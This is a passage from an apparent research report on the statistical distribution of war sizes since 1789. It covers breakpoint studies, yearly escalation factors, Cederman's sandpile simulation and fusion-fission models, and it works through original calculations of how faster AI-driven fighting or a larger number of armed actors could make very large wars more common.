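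*Pi-Change* (2026) also finds two dominant breaks in the Correlates of War data and drops several others that an older method selects. But its analysis assumed from the start that changes were likely around 1914 and 1939, so its agreement adds little independent support.

### Why the studies disagree

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, show which choices matter most. They used a list of 574 wars, including civil wars, and measured each war's size as deaths per 100,000 people in the world. For each size, they took the share of earlier wars that reached it as the chance for each later war, then calculated how likely it was that so few later wars would reach it. For example, of the 362 wars up to 1945, only the Second World War killed at least 781 people per 100,000. None of the 212 later wars did, but if each had a 1 in 362 chance, that would happen 56% of the time.

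With a break at 1945, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level for any war size. With a break at 1950, they could reject it for many sizes, sometimes at the 1% level. The main difference is that the later break puts the Korean War and the second phase of the Chinese Civil War, which both began between those dates, in the earlier period. A conclusion that depends on how two wars are classified is fragile, especially since the researchers chose both dates knowing how the wars had turned out.

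Spagat and van Weezel then isolated the effect of each choice. Switching to the Correlates of War list made little difference. Leaving out civil wars weakened the result, probably because it shrank the sample. When they didn't divide by world population, they found nothing close to a significant decline.

The world's population grew from about one billion in the early nineteenth century to about six billion in 2000, so the same number of deaths became a sixth as large a share of humanity. Given Clauset's tail exponent, wars above any given share would have become about 2.6 times rarer over that period even if the process that produces wars had not changed. Fagan and colleagues also warn that changes in population growth can interfere with the search for breaks in data scaled by population.

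Spagat and van Weezel say that their result does not refute Clauset's. The AI argument depends on whether the process that generates wars would stay the same. Absolute deaths are a better guide to that than deaths per person, which could fall solely because the population grew.

The choice of dataset matters more for the onset rate. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Wars began at a rate of about 1.34 a year up to 1950 and 0.80 a year afterwards. Chance would produce such a drop less than once in 10,000 times. In the Correlates of War interstate list, by contrast, the nineteenth-century onset rate is only half that of later periods. Because that list requires states to be diplomatically recognized, it includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913.

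Wars seem to have become rarer after 1950, but there is little sign that a larger share of them were small. Of the 49 wars in Project Mars after 1950, 28 killed more than the median for the whole dataset, compared with 98 of the 203 earlier ones. Three wars in the nineteenth century had more than 100,000 killed in action, as did seven between 1900 and 1950 and four since.

Better medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died. Spagat and colleagues count this as part of the reason battle deaths have declined, not as an objection to the claim that they have. If medicine saved a similar share of soldiers in every war, it would not affect the exponent.

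### How large a change could go unnoticed

None of the studies that find no change can rule out a fairly large one. Spagat and colleagues calculated that if the onset rate for wars above the median size had dropped by 30% in 1950, their test would have had less than an even chance of detecting it. The test would probably also miss a 10% or 20% drop in the rate for wars of all sizes, even from its high nineteenth-century level.

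Changes in the exponent are harder to detect. If half of the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold came before an upheaval and half after it, the estimated tail exponent for each half would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the two would have to differ by about 0.3 to be convincingly different. A rise from 0.53 to 0.83 would be only just detectable, even though it would make wars a thousand times the minimum size about eight times rarer. The shift at the French Revolution was also about 0.3.

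A change in the distribution is hard to date, even with much more data than real lists of wars provide. Fagan and colleagues generated artificial sequences of 600 wars in which the scaling exponent changed from 2.05 to 2.55 halfway through. Their best method placed only about a third of its breaks within eight wars (roughly three years of history) of the true one. Since the real lists are far shorter, one would expect estimated dates for the postwar break to vary about as much as they do, from 1945 to the 1970s.

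Adding older wars to the data does not necessarily make a recent change easier to detect. Cirillo and Taleb found no change across about two thousand years, but Spagat and van Weezel compare their approach to flipping a fair coin 500 times and then a coin with a 30% chance of heads 65 times. A test on all 565 flips together would probably not reveal that the second coin was biased. Cirillo and Taleb had also not released their data, so others could not test the recent period separately.

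The far tail is the least certain part of the distribution. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the record would look the same if wars with more than five million battle deaths had become almost impossible after 1945, since no later war came near that size. The opposite change would be just as hard to see. Nuclear weapons may have made wars between great powers less likely but far deadlier if they happen. Clauset says that "a large war today between major powers could be very large indeed". His conclusion that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic therefore holds for wars of the sizes on his list, but not for larger ones.

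### Two readings for AI

The record since 1789 can support the view that AI would not change the distribution of war sizes. Industrialisation, air power and nuclear weapons all arrived in that period, but researchers have not agreed on any lasting change in the distribution. If AI mainly gives states better weapons, this is a weak reason to expect the same again, because the tests could have missed a lot.

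The postwar record also depended on people learning restraint. Spagat and colleagues draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that American leaders had hardly considered limited war before Korea. That war came close to becoming nuclear, and both sides learned from it that trying to overturn the status quo by force was dangerous. They then had decades to manage their rivalry. A fast change in military technology might leave less time to learn such lessons.

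Even the apparent stability may be a coincidence. Clauset suggests that wars elsewhere, notably in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, may have offset the new peace in Europe. If so, the global distribution held steady because unrelated changes cancelled out, and there is no particular reason to expect it to stay steady with AI.

The French Revolution suggests that an upheaval can change the distribution. If Cederman and colleagues are right, the exponent changed because states could bring far more people into a war, not because those people had better weapons. AI could be a change of that kind, since autonomous weapons might remove the need for willing soldiers. If Clauset's tail exponent fell by 0.3, as the exponent for major-power wars did around 1789, about 20 of every 100 wars with at least 10,000 deaths would reach ten million, instead of two or three.

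That calculation shows how much is at stake and is not a forecast. AI might not push the exponent in the same direction. In the mobilisation model, the enemy's preparations help a government persuade its citizens to fight, a step it could skip with machines. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore speed up mobilisation while weakening one of the feedbacks that made it spread.

The change in 1789 undermines any fixed estimate of risk more than the idea that war sizes form a continuum. On logarithmic axes, large wars before 1789 lie close to one straight line, and those after it lie close to another with a different slope. The French Revolution seems to have made wars with a million deaths about four times as common among large wars, without creating a separate group of total wars.

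## How single wars grow and what faster escalation would do

A war can become large by starting with heavy fighting, by lasting a long time, or by intensifying. If most large wars begin small and intensify, AI could change the distribution of war sizes by changing how quickly wars escalate or how quickly people end them.

### Yearly battle deaths since 1946

The main evidence comes from *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, which Clauset wrote with the political scientists Cederman, Barbara Walter and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science Advances* in August 2026. The paper uses a PRIO dataset that gives each conflict's battle deaths for every year from 1946 to 2008 in which the conflict killed at least 25 people. The dataset covers 1,714 years of fighting in 299 civil wars, but only 119 years in 22 interstate wars.

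The researchers describe each war by its deaths in the first year, $x_1$, and a series of escalation factors. An escalation factor is one year's battle deaths divided by those of the year before:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{x_{t+1}}{x_t}$$

If a war kills 2,000 people in its first year and its next two yearly factors are 5 and 0.5, it kills 10,000 in its second year and 5,000 in its third, for a total of 17,000. Real wars can change this abruptly. Guatemala's civil war killed around 2,000 people a year for most of its three decades, but the toll briefly rose to 10,000 a year in the early 1980s. In Afghanistan, annual deaths fell from around 30,000 to around 5,000 after Soviet forces withdrew.

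In the civil wars, 44% of the factors are exactly 1, meaning no change. The true share is probably lower, because for many conflicts the dataset divides total deaths evenly across the years. The other factors are almost symmetric, so a tenfold rise is about as likely as a tenfold fall. In each further year of a war, deaths have about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold.

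If a war's death rate is equally likely to be multiplied or divided by the same factor, the average death rate rises. For example, if a war with 10,000 deaths a year is equally likely to become ten times larger or ten times smaller, the average of the two outcomes is 50,500 deaths a year. Several increases in a row produce an enormous war, while several decreases in a row can prevent at most 10,000 deaths a year.

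Both sides of the distribution of factors are close to a power law with a scaling exponent of about 2.1, so the chance that deaths rise by a factor of at least $k$ in a year falls roughly as $k^{-1.1}$. A test found no significant difference between the 97 factors from interstate wars and those from civil wars (p = 0.16), but with so few interstate factors, it would probably miss a moderate difference.

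The symmetry is a problem for one common theory of how wars end. On that theory, wars should tend to calm down over time, because fighting shows each side how strong the other is and so makes a settlement easier to reach. The researchers suggest that commitment problems may be part of the explanation. Two sides can agree about who is stronger and still keep fighting if neither trusts the other to honour a deal.

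Duration accounts for about 30% of the variation in severity among civil wars and 45% among interstate wars. Pooling the two types lowers the figure to 15%, because civil wars tend to be longer but smaller. This record has almost no interstate wars that were both short and very large, so a war that AI compressed into a few weeks and that still killed millions would have hardly any precedent in it.

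### Simulated wars with and without escalation

The researchers simulated civil wars in two ways to test whether escalation is needed to explain their sizes. The simulation without escalation multiplied a duration by a first-year death toll, both drawn at random from real wars. The simulation with escalation also drew an escalation factor for each later year from real wars that were about as intense at the time.

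The version without escalation produces too few civil wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. It produces about the right number of very large ones, but does so by keeping them at full intensity for longer than real wars of that size. The version with escalation matches the whole distribution with no adjustable parameters. This is a less demanding test than it seems, because the simulation's inputs come from the same wars it is meant to reproduce. But it shows that how civil wars start, how long they last and how much they vary from year to year are enough to explain their sizes.

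The researchers had too few yearly figures to do the same for interstate wars, so they took the first-year tolls of civil wars and multiplied them by 20 to allow for the heavier fighting between states. They drew factors from the civil-war data regardless of the war's current size, then compared the results with the 95 interstate wars since 1823.

| Simulation | Result for interstate wars |
|---|---|
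| No escalation, starting from the tolls of one-year interstate wars | Too few large wars |
| One escalation factor a year | Heavy tail, but slightly too few of the very largest wars |
| Two factors a year | Close fit |
| Three factors a year | About as good as two |
| One factor a year, with the longer durations of civil wars | Wars too large, but a similar tail |
| One factor a year from a smooth curve without the spike at 1 | About as good as two factors a year |

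The preprint presents the version with two factors a year as the best of its three main simulations, and suggests that interstate wars escalate faster than civil wars. The evidence for this is weak, since three factors a year fit about as well, and so does a single factor from the smooth curve. There is also some doubt about what the simulation did, because the main text describes two separate draws, which often partly cancel, while the appendix describes squaring a single draw, which makes every change more extreme.

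All five simulations with escalation produce roughly the right distribution. The preprint says that escalation dynamics "explain" Richardson's power law, while the abstract in *Science Advances* calls escalation "a plausible mechanism" for it. The more cautious wording seems right, because the simulations show that escalation of this kind could have produced the sizes of interstate wars, but the yearly data come mostly from civil wars.

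Escalation also makes it very hard to predict how large a war will become. In simulations of civil wars beginning in 2025 in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the wars in each country killed between 1,000 and one million people. A country's population is little help in predicting the toll, because it has almost no correlation with battle deaths in the first year of a civil war. If conflicts among AI-armed actors grew in the same way, their final size would be uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, even with good information about who was fighting and how the fighting began.

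### Why large civil wars tend to shrink

Since 1946, the average interstate war has killed about 93,000 combatants and lasted 2.1 years. The average civil war has lasted longer, 3.5 years, but killed only about 21,000. The difference lies partly in how the wars start and partly in what happens once the fighting becomes intense.

When a civil war kills more than about 500 people in a year, the next year tends to be less deadly. The tendency grows steadily stronger at higher death tolls. Large interstate wars show no such tendency, so their next year is as likely to be worse as better. (Small wars of both kinds appear to escalate, but this is because the dataset drops any year with fewer than 25 deaths. A small war can only remain in the data by staying above that level.)

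The difference may have several causes. A civil war usually draws its fighters from a single country, and rebels have trouble replacing their losses. States can raise taxes and conscript soldiers, and other states may join in. Foreign backing can ease these limits on a civil war, as it probably did in Greece, where 154,000 people died in battle between 1946 and 1949 out of a population of 7.4 million. If limited capacity is the reason, civil wars in which the rebels act like a state, as in China and the United States, should be able to escalate further.

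The researchers have not tested these explanations, and the contrast is based on few interstate wars. Part of the decline in civil wars could also be regression to the mean, since a more typical year often follows an unusually deadly one even if nothing is restraining the war.

An organisation run largely by AI might legally resemble a rebel group but have no trouble finding recruits, since its fighters would be machines. If large civil wars shrink because of a shortage of people, such a group's wars could grow more like those between states until it ran short of hardware or electricity.

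### A calculation of the effect of speed

The effect of speed is easiest to see in a simpler model of terrorism. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, the potential size of an attack grows exponentially with the time that terrorists spend planning it. The chance that they carry it out falls exponentially with that time, because at each step there is a small chance that they are caught or give up. Suppose the potential size grows at rate $g$ and the planners are stopped at rate $h$. An attack takes time $\ln(x)/g$ to reach size $x$, and the chance that the plan survives that long is

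$$e^{-h\ln(x)/g} = x^{-h/g}$$

This is a power law with a tail exponent of $h/g$. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) points out that the exponent depends only on the two rates. If planning and policing both became twice as fast, the distribution of attack sizes would stay the same, but if only planning did, the exponent would halve.

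War differs because fighting can ease as well as intensify. The following calculation allows for this. It is original to this report and much simplified.

Let $Y$ be the natural logarithm of one escalation factor. Suppose that large rises and large falls are equally likely and that both become exponentially rarer at rate $a$, so that $Y$ has density $\frac{a}{2}e^{-a|y|}$. On a logarithmic scale, this is the shape that the researchers fitted to the yearly data. Suppose also that the war ends with probability $p$ after each step, whatever its size. For small enough $s$, the average value of $e^{sY}$ is

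$$M(s) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 - s^2}$$

Escalation factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average for $n$ independent steps is $M(s)^n$. The war has exactly $n$ steps with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding up all the possible lengths gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{n-1}M(s)^n = \frac{pM(s)}{1-(1-p)M(s)} = \frac{pa^2}{pa^2 - s^2}$$

This is the formula for a single step with $a$ replaced by $a\sqrt{p}$. Since the formula determines the distribution, the whole war behaves like one large step with rate $a\sqrt{p}$. The chance that the fighting ends at least $k$ times as intense as it began is

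$$\frac{1}{2}k^{-a\sqrt{p}}$$

So the final intensity of wars follows a power law with a tail exponent of $a\sqrt{p}$. In the yearly data, $a$ is about 1.1. Interstate wars since 1946 have lasted 2.1 years on average, so with one step a year, $p$ is about 0.48. The table shows what happens if wars have two or four times as many steps before they end. Its third column is calculated as if the exponent applied to total deaths.

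| Chance of ending after each step | Tail exponent | Of 100 wars with at least 10,000 deaths, number reaching 10 million | Tail exponent if 44% of steps bring no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.24 | 0.54 | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 7.2 | 0.49 |

With twice as many steps, the exponent is 0.54, almost the same as Clauset's 0.53 for real interstate wars. The match is partly luck, since including the years without change raises the exponent to 0.66, as the last column shows. The fitted curve also gives a yearly risk of a tenfold rise of about 2%, compared with the researchers' 1%, so it may make very large wars too common.

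The calculation gives the intensity of the fighting when a war ends, while a war's size is its total deaths over all years. That total lies between the deaths in the worst year and that number multiplied by the war's length in years. Very long wars are rare in this model, so adding up the years makes wars larger but does not change the slope of the far tail. The wide spread in first-year deaths matters more than this difference, because it bends the curve over the range where most wars lie.

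A real war's chance of ending also changes over time. For civil wars, the fitted rate falls from 0.57 a year in the first few years to 0.09 a year after that, so wars that continue past the early years tend to last a long time. If interstate wars followed a similar pattern, their tail would be heavier than in the table. Successive escalation factors are not quite independent either. In civil wars, the first tends to be a rise of about 25% and the second a fall of about 15%.

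The power law does not depend on these simplifications. *Modulated Branching Processes, Origins of Power Laws and Queueing Duality* (2007) proves that repeated multiplication produces a power-law tail under quite general conditions, provided the chance that the process is still running falls exponentially with time. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) extends this kind of result to cases where the steps and the chance of stopping change with conditions, as they would if a war alternated between intense and quiet phases. The exponent does depend on the details, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

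### Only the relative speed matters

The calculation counts steps and takes no account of how long they last. To bring in time, suppose that a war has $r$ steps a month and that people end wars at a rate of $h$ a month. The chance of ending after each step is then about $h/r$, and the tail exponent is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{h}{r}}$$

If fighting and peacemaking speed up equally, $h/r$ and the distribution of war sizes stay the same. Wars would end sooner but kill as many people. If fighting becomes twice as fast and peacemaking does not, the exponent falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Clauset's exponent for real wars would fall from 0.53 to about 0.37. Of 100 wars with at least 10,000 deaths, seven or eight would then reach ten million, instead of two or three. If only peacemaking became twice as fast, fewer than one in 100 would.

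The square root appears because rises and falls in intensity partly cancel. If AI made fighting intensify steadily, with few falls, war would behave more like the terrorism model, and doubling only the speed of fighting would halve the exponent.

AI could also change the size of each step. Cutting the typical step by about 30% on a logarithmic scale would offset a doubling in the number of steps. Wargame experiments could test whether AI systems tend to take larger steps than people do, which can't be inferred from the systems' speed.

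### Reasons to expect faster fighting

Armed forces are already using AI to fight faster. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the United States is using AI in its war against Iran to speed up targeting by getting information to commanders sooner. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) expect governments with advanced AI to be able to make decisions in real time.

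Several of the usual ways of containing a war depend on people having time to act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that shorter decision times could cause errors and make hotlines between governments less useful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that major powers have often been able to restrain the side they arm in a proxy war, but that autonomous weapons and compressed timelines leave less room for this. The paper also predicts that disinformation and fake media will make communication in a crisis less trustworthy, which could slow peacemaking even as fighting speeds up.

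*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares automated retaliation to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed. The comparison shows how a rapid spiral can develop without anyone intending it. But an exchange can suspend trading and cancel trades, while nobody has the authority to halt a war between two states, and deaths cannot be reversed.

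Some of these concerns are about how wars begin, not how they grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses the danger that governments will have less time to decide in a crisis and may let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If hurried decisions only start more wars, the proportions of small and large wars stay the same. The tail becomes heavier only if decisions are still hurried after a war begins, or if the extra wars start at a much higher intensity. An automated nuclear launch would clearly start a war at a much higher intensity, and a model of gradual steps does not describe it well.

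### Reasons to expect faster peacemaking

AI might also help people avoid or end wars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it may improve detection and analysis, although automation may leave less time to check the results. Better warning would prevent some retaliation by making it easier to tell an accident from an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that AI could make the decisions delegated to it more rationally than people would.

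The argument that AI would speed up negotiation is more speculative. AI systems could draft and compare thousands of possible settlements in a day and monitor a ceasefire continuously. But governments would still need to persuade their citizens and commanders to accept a settlement, which may take as long as it does now. They would also need to know whom to negotiate with, and Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence.

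AI could also end wars sooner by making victory more decisive. If one side could quickly disable the other's weapons with few casualties, the war would have few chances to escalate. But ending wars sooner would not always keep them small. The calculation assumes that a war is equally likely to end after any step, whereas a side may win because its last step was a devastating attack. If wars ended sooner for that reason, the tail could stay as heavy as before.

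The effect of faster escalation depends largely on whether wars end because of what happens in the fighting or because of how much time has passed. If wars end because armies run out of soldiers or equipment, or because governments learn from their defeats that they cannot win, faster fighting would also end them sooner. Elections, public opinion and talks between leaders follow the calendar much more closely, so if they end wars, faster fighting would allow more escalation before they take effect.

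Earlier technologies often sped up both fighting and peacemaking. The telegraph, for example, carried orders to armies and messages between governments. If fighting and peacemaking kept pace with each other over the past two centuries, that could be part of why the distribution of war sizes seems to have changed so little, though nobody has tested this explanation. There is at least some reason to expect AI to speed up fighting more than peacemaking, because armed forces can automate targeting on their own, while a settlement requires both sides to trust it.

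### What a very large difference in speed would do

Computers can act thousands of times faster than people, so the difference could be much larger than a factor of two. If there were about 28 times as many steps for each chance to end a war, Clauset's exponent would fall from 0.53 to 0.1 under the formula. Of 100 wars with at least 10,000 deaths, about 32 would reach a billion deaths. About 10 would end with between 10 million and 100 million deaths, and about 8 with between 100 million and a billion.

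Those 32 wars could not kill more people than are alive, so their sizes would cluster near that limit instead of spreading over ever larger values, as they would in a power law without limits. The distribution would still have no gap, but it would have a cluster of near-total disasters. Somewhat faster escalation is therefore compatible with the claim that AI disasters would form a continuum, but a very lopsided increase in speed would make the outcomes look much more like all-or-nothing.

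Physical limits would probably prevent most wars from escalating that much. AI can choose a target in seconds, but missiles still take time to build and move into place. Once the combatants had used up their existing weapons, fighting could grow only as fast as factories could replace them. This limit is much weaker for states with large nuclear arsenals, which already have the weapons to turn a small war into an enormous one.

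## Simulations of many actors and what a larger number would do

A war can also grow when other actors join it. Austria-Hungary and Serbia began the First World War alone, and within about a week most of Europe's great powers were fighting. Researchers have studied this kind of growth by simulating many states or armed groups. These simulations are the best available guide to what would happen if AI increased the number of actors able to fight, although nobody built them with AI in mind.

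### How Cederman's model works

Cederman published the best-known simulation in 2003. The manuscript of the article, *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles*, which a blog reposted in 2010, sets out the rules in full. The world is a grid of 50 by 50 provinces, and about 200 states share it at the start. Every province produces one unit of resources. The simulation then repeats four steps thousands of times:

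1. Each state collects resources from its provinces. It receives everything its capital produces, but less from provinces further away.
2. It spreads half its resources evenly over its borders and sends the rest to where its neighbours are strongest or already fighting. A war on one border therefore weakens the others.
3. It decides whether to attack. In quiet times, a state considers an unprovoked attack in only one period out of 100, and it usually needs about three times its neighbour's strength at that border to go ahead. The neighbour always fights back.
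4. If one side is strong enough, it wins the battle. A successful attacker takes one province. If that province is the capital, the losing state collapses and its other provinces become independent.

Wars spread in Cederman's model because a state goes on alert when it or one of its neighbours is at war. It then considers attacking in every period, a hundred times as often as before. Cederman calls this contextual activation. The idea is that a conquest strengthens one state and weakens another, which gives the states around them new opportunities and new reasons to worry.

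Technology extends how far a state's power reaches. The share of a province's resources that a capital at distance $d$ can use is

$$f(d) = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + (d/d_0)^3}$$

The same formula reduces the strength of an army fighting far from its capital. With the best available technology, $d_0$ rises from 2 to 22 during a run, so a province ten squares away goes from providing 11% of its resources to 92%. In each period, a state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching up with the latest technology, so two neighbours can have very different reach.

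### The sandpile analogy

The physicist Per Bak used a sandpile to explain how small, steady pressures can cause events of every size. Grains fall onto the pile one at a time, and friction holds them in place until part of the slope becomes too steep. A grain then slides and may knock others loose. Most slides are small, but occasionally one crosses the whole pile. The size of a slide depends on how much strain the pile has already built up, not on anything special about the grain that starts it.

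In Cederman's model, new technology corresponds to the falling sand, and a war that spreads from one neighbour to the next corresponds to the slide. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001), an earlier draft with somewhat different rules, compares friction to the caution that keeps states from attacking until they have a large advantage.

The analogy is imperfect because Cederman had to adjust his model carefully so that it would "simmer" without "boiling over" into constant war. A sandpile reaches its critical slope without anyone adjusting it, which is why physicists call the process self-organised. Cederman accepts that his model does not fully meet that definition.

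### Results with and without each mechanism

Cederman counted wars from period 500, when technology starts to advance, to period 10,500. In a sample run, conquest reduced the number of states from 205 to 35 over that time. *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence* (Cederman 2008) gives a tail exponent of 0.64 for the 218 wars in this run. The largest war destroyed more than 10,000 times as many resources as the smallest.

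He then repeated the simulation with different random numbers and different rules. The table shows the median result for each version.

| Version | Largest war relative to smallest | Fit to a straight line (R²) | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | Over 10,000 times | 0.991 | 0.55 |
| Reach grows half as much | About 5,000 times | 0.980 | 0.62 |
| Reach does not grow | About 25 times | 0.941 | No power law |
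| No contextual activation | Not given | Below 0.941 | No power law |
| Larger grid with 450 states | About 40,000 times | 0.993 | Somewhat above 0.55 |

War sizes in the model vary by a factor of only about 25 without technological change, and the power law also disappears without contextual activation. The model therefore produces a wide range of war sizes only if wars can spread and something keeps upsetting the balance of power.

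The exponents are less informative than this contrast. Cederman estimated them by fitting straight lines to logarithmic graphs, a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman later warned against, and he did not test other curves. The exponent also depends on how long a lull can last before renewed fighting counts as a new war. The median exponent is 0.50 when the limit is 40 periods, and the exponent is 0.60 when the limit is 10. The same straight-line method gave 0.41 for real wars, so the model produces a tail of about the right kind but does not predict its exact slope.

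Larger technological shocks make the tail heavier. In the 2003 model, new technology extends a state's reach, and the tail exponent is lower when reach grows more. In the 2001 draft, new technology instead reduces the advantage a state needs to attack. The exponent was 0.75 when that required advantage fell by 5% and 0.41 when it fell by 15%.

AI fits the role of the falling sand quite well, because it will probably reach some states before others and could upset balances that older weapons had left in place. This supports the premise that the causes of the historical pattern would also act among AI-armed actors. But grains have to fall slowly enough for one slide to finish before the next begins. If AI upset many balances within a few years, separate wars could merge.

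In one of his tests, Cederman lowered the advantage needed for an attack from 3:1 to 2.5:1, and had to halve the growth in armies' reach to stop the runs from turning into one big conflict. So the model that produces wars of every size can also produce a single system-wide war if attacking is easy enough and armies can reach far enough.

The model leaves out several things that matter more for AI than for past wars. Its states can fight only their neighbours, and they fight for territory, whereas AI-armed actors could attack computer networks on another continent or fight over chips and electricity. The model also has no alliances or civil wars.

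### Fighting groups that merge and break up

A second family of simulations describes the fighting inside a war. Neil Johnson, Michael Spagat and their co-authors developed the fusion-fission model, in which groups of fighters merge (fusion) and occasionally scatter when they sense danger (fission). In the simplest version, the program repeatedly picks a group, with larger groups more likely to be picked. The group usually merges with another, but with a small probability $\nu$ it breaks up into single fighters.

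The distribution of group sizes eventually settles down. Let $m_s$ be the share of all fighters who belong to groups of size $s$. For groups of more than one fighter, the rate at which groups of each size disappear must equal the rate at which smaller groups merge to form them:

$$(2-\nu)\,m_s = (1-\nu)\sum_{i+j=s} m_i m_j$$

When $\nu$ is small, the share of fighters in groups of size $s$ falls roughly as $s^{-3/2}$. Dividing this share by $s$ gives the number of groups of that size, which falls as $s^{-5/2}$. If a group kills people in proportion to its size, deaths per event follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5.

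This exponent does not depend on the total number of fighters. Adding more fighters of the same kind produces more groups, but the proportions between small and large groups stay the same. How far the power law extends depends on how well large groups hold together. It extends to groups of about 40,000 fighters when the chance of breaking up at each step is 1%, but only to groups of about 360 when the chance is 10%.

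The exponent changes if large groups are harder or easier to break up than the simplest version of the theory assumes. The full theory allows values from 1.5, for fighters organised like a regular army, to 3.5, for scattered guerrillas. AI could lower the exponent by helping large groups coordinate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says AI could plausibly replace some of the decades of training and funding behind today's proxy networks, but that the evidence is thin.

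### From single events to whole wars

*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* showed with simulated wars that adding up such events can produce the lower exponent of whole wars. For each of 1,000 wars, Spagat and his co-authors drew an event exponent from a bell curve centred on 2.5 and a number of events from a log-normal distribution. The largest wars happened to have both many events and an unusually high share of deadly ones.

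However, some of the heavy tail was built into the simulation's inputs. The log-normal distribution made a few wars far longer than the rest. With the spread used in the simulation, about one war in six also had an event exponent below 2, which implies an infinite average event size. The simulation does not explain why some wars have so many more events than others.

Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, applied the theory to fighting between 2023 and 2025. In Yemen, their estimated exponent was 3.0 to 3.3 up to January 2025, 2.9 in early 2025 and 2.5 from April to July, when large battles took place. It then rose to 3.5. In Syria, the estimate fell from 2.9 to 2.6, then rose to 3.5. They interpret the falls as fighters gathering into larger groups and suggest that a falling exponent could give early warning of escalation.

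The test is weak. Any estimate between 1.5 and 3.5 would have been compatible with the theory, and Abdou and Johnson deliberately did not compare the power law with other curves. Some of the deadliest events were airstrikes and an explosion at a petrol station, whose death tolls have little to do with the number of fighters in a group. According to earlier work by Spagat and his co-authors, the project that supplied the data enters 10 deaths when the true number is unknown.

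Another problem is that Abdou and Johnson used a formula for continuous quantities, which works poorly for very small death counts. In four of the five Yemeni periods, their fit starts at one or two deaths. Using the equivalent formula for whole numbers lowers the last Yemeni estimate from 3.5 to about 2.25. With this correction, the estimates still fall before the July battles, but most of the rise afterwards disappears.

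### How many more wars a larger number of actors would bring

More actors could mean more wars, larger wars or both. It helps to consider the onset rate first, assuming the shape of the tail stays the same.

With $N$ actors, there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs that could fight. Eight actors form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, so doubling the number of actors more than quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair had the same independent chance of war, wars would become more than four times as frequent.

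Pairs do not fight independently, however. An actor fighting one rival has fewer resources left to fight another, as in Cederman's model, and most pairs have little to fight about. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 today, so the number of pairs has grown about 14-fold. Yet in the Project Mars data, wars began less often after 1950 than before. Other things changed too, so the number of states may still matter, but the decline shows that counting pairs can be badly misleading.

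Even a modest rise in the number of wars greatly increases the typical size of the largest one. For a power law with tail exponent $k$, that size grows as $n^{1/k}$, where $n$ is the number of wars. At Clauset's exponent of 0.53, doubling the number of wars multiplies it by $2^{1/0.53}$, or about 3.7. The table applies this to a change from eight actors to sixteen.

| How the onset rate depends on the number of actors | Number of wars | Typical largest war |
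|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| In proportion to actors | 2 times as many | 3.7 times larger |
| In proportion to pairs | 4.3 times as many | 16 times larger |

For 51 wars above Clauset's threshold, the formula gives a typical largest war of about 24 million battle deaths, not far from the toll of the Second World War. For 102 wars, it gives about 88 million. No war has been that large, so the second estimate depends on the power law holding beyond the sizes recorded so far.

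The risk of a war passing a fixed size rises more slowly than the size of the largest war, because in a heavy tail, wars of very different sizes are almost equally unlikely. On the fitted curve, doubling the frequency of wars would raise the chance of at least one war the size of the Second World War in a century from 37% to about 60%.

New actors may also be small. Suppose the same resources are divided among twice as many actors, the number of wars doubles, and each war becomes half as deadly. Because the tail is so heavy, the typical largest war would still be about 1.85 times as large, and there would be about 39% more wars above any given size.

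This calculation probably understates the effect of limited resources, because two small armed groups may be unable to kill ten million people. If so, wars between small actors would have a low cutoff, and the far tail would depend on how often other actors join them.

### When actors draw each other in

The following calculation is original to this report and shows how much joining could enlarge a war. Suppose a war starts between two actors and each participant draws in $R$ others on average, who can then draw in more. If $R$ is below 1 and there are many actors who decide independently, the average war ends up with $2/(1-R)$ participants.

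| Others drawn in by each participant (R) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 3 participants on average |
| 0.8 | 10 participants on average |
| 1.6 | 87% of wars spread to about 64% of all actors; the others stop at about 5 participants on average |

Close to $R = 1$, the number of participants follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. That is similar to the exponent for real war deaths, but the match may be a coincidence, since one measures participants and the other measures deaths. When $R$ is above 1, most wars spread to a large part of the system, a few stay small, and very few fall in between.

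Whether a larger number of actors raises $R$ depends on how many others each one is connected to. Doubling the number of actors could double $R$ if everyone can fight or help everyone else, but $R$ stays about the same if each actor deals with the same few neighbours as before. Cederman's larger grid is an example of the second case, with 450 states instead of 200 but no more crowding, and the power law remained. Having more AI-armed actors is therefore more worrying if distance no longer limits whom they can fight.

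Alliances can spread wars. Cederman cites evidence that states are more likely to join a war when an ally is fighting than when a neighbour is. But alliances can also deter attacks. In his preliminary experiments for the 2001 draft, purely defensive arrangements made the simulated world more peaceful and prevented large wars.

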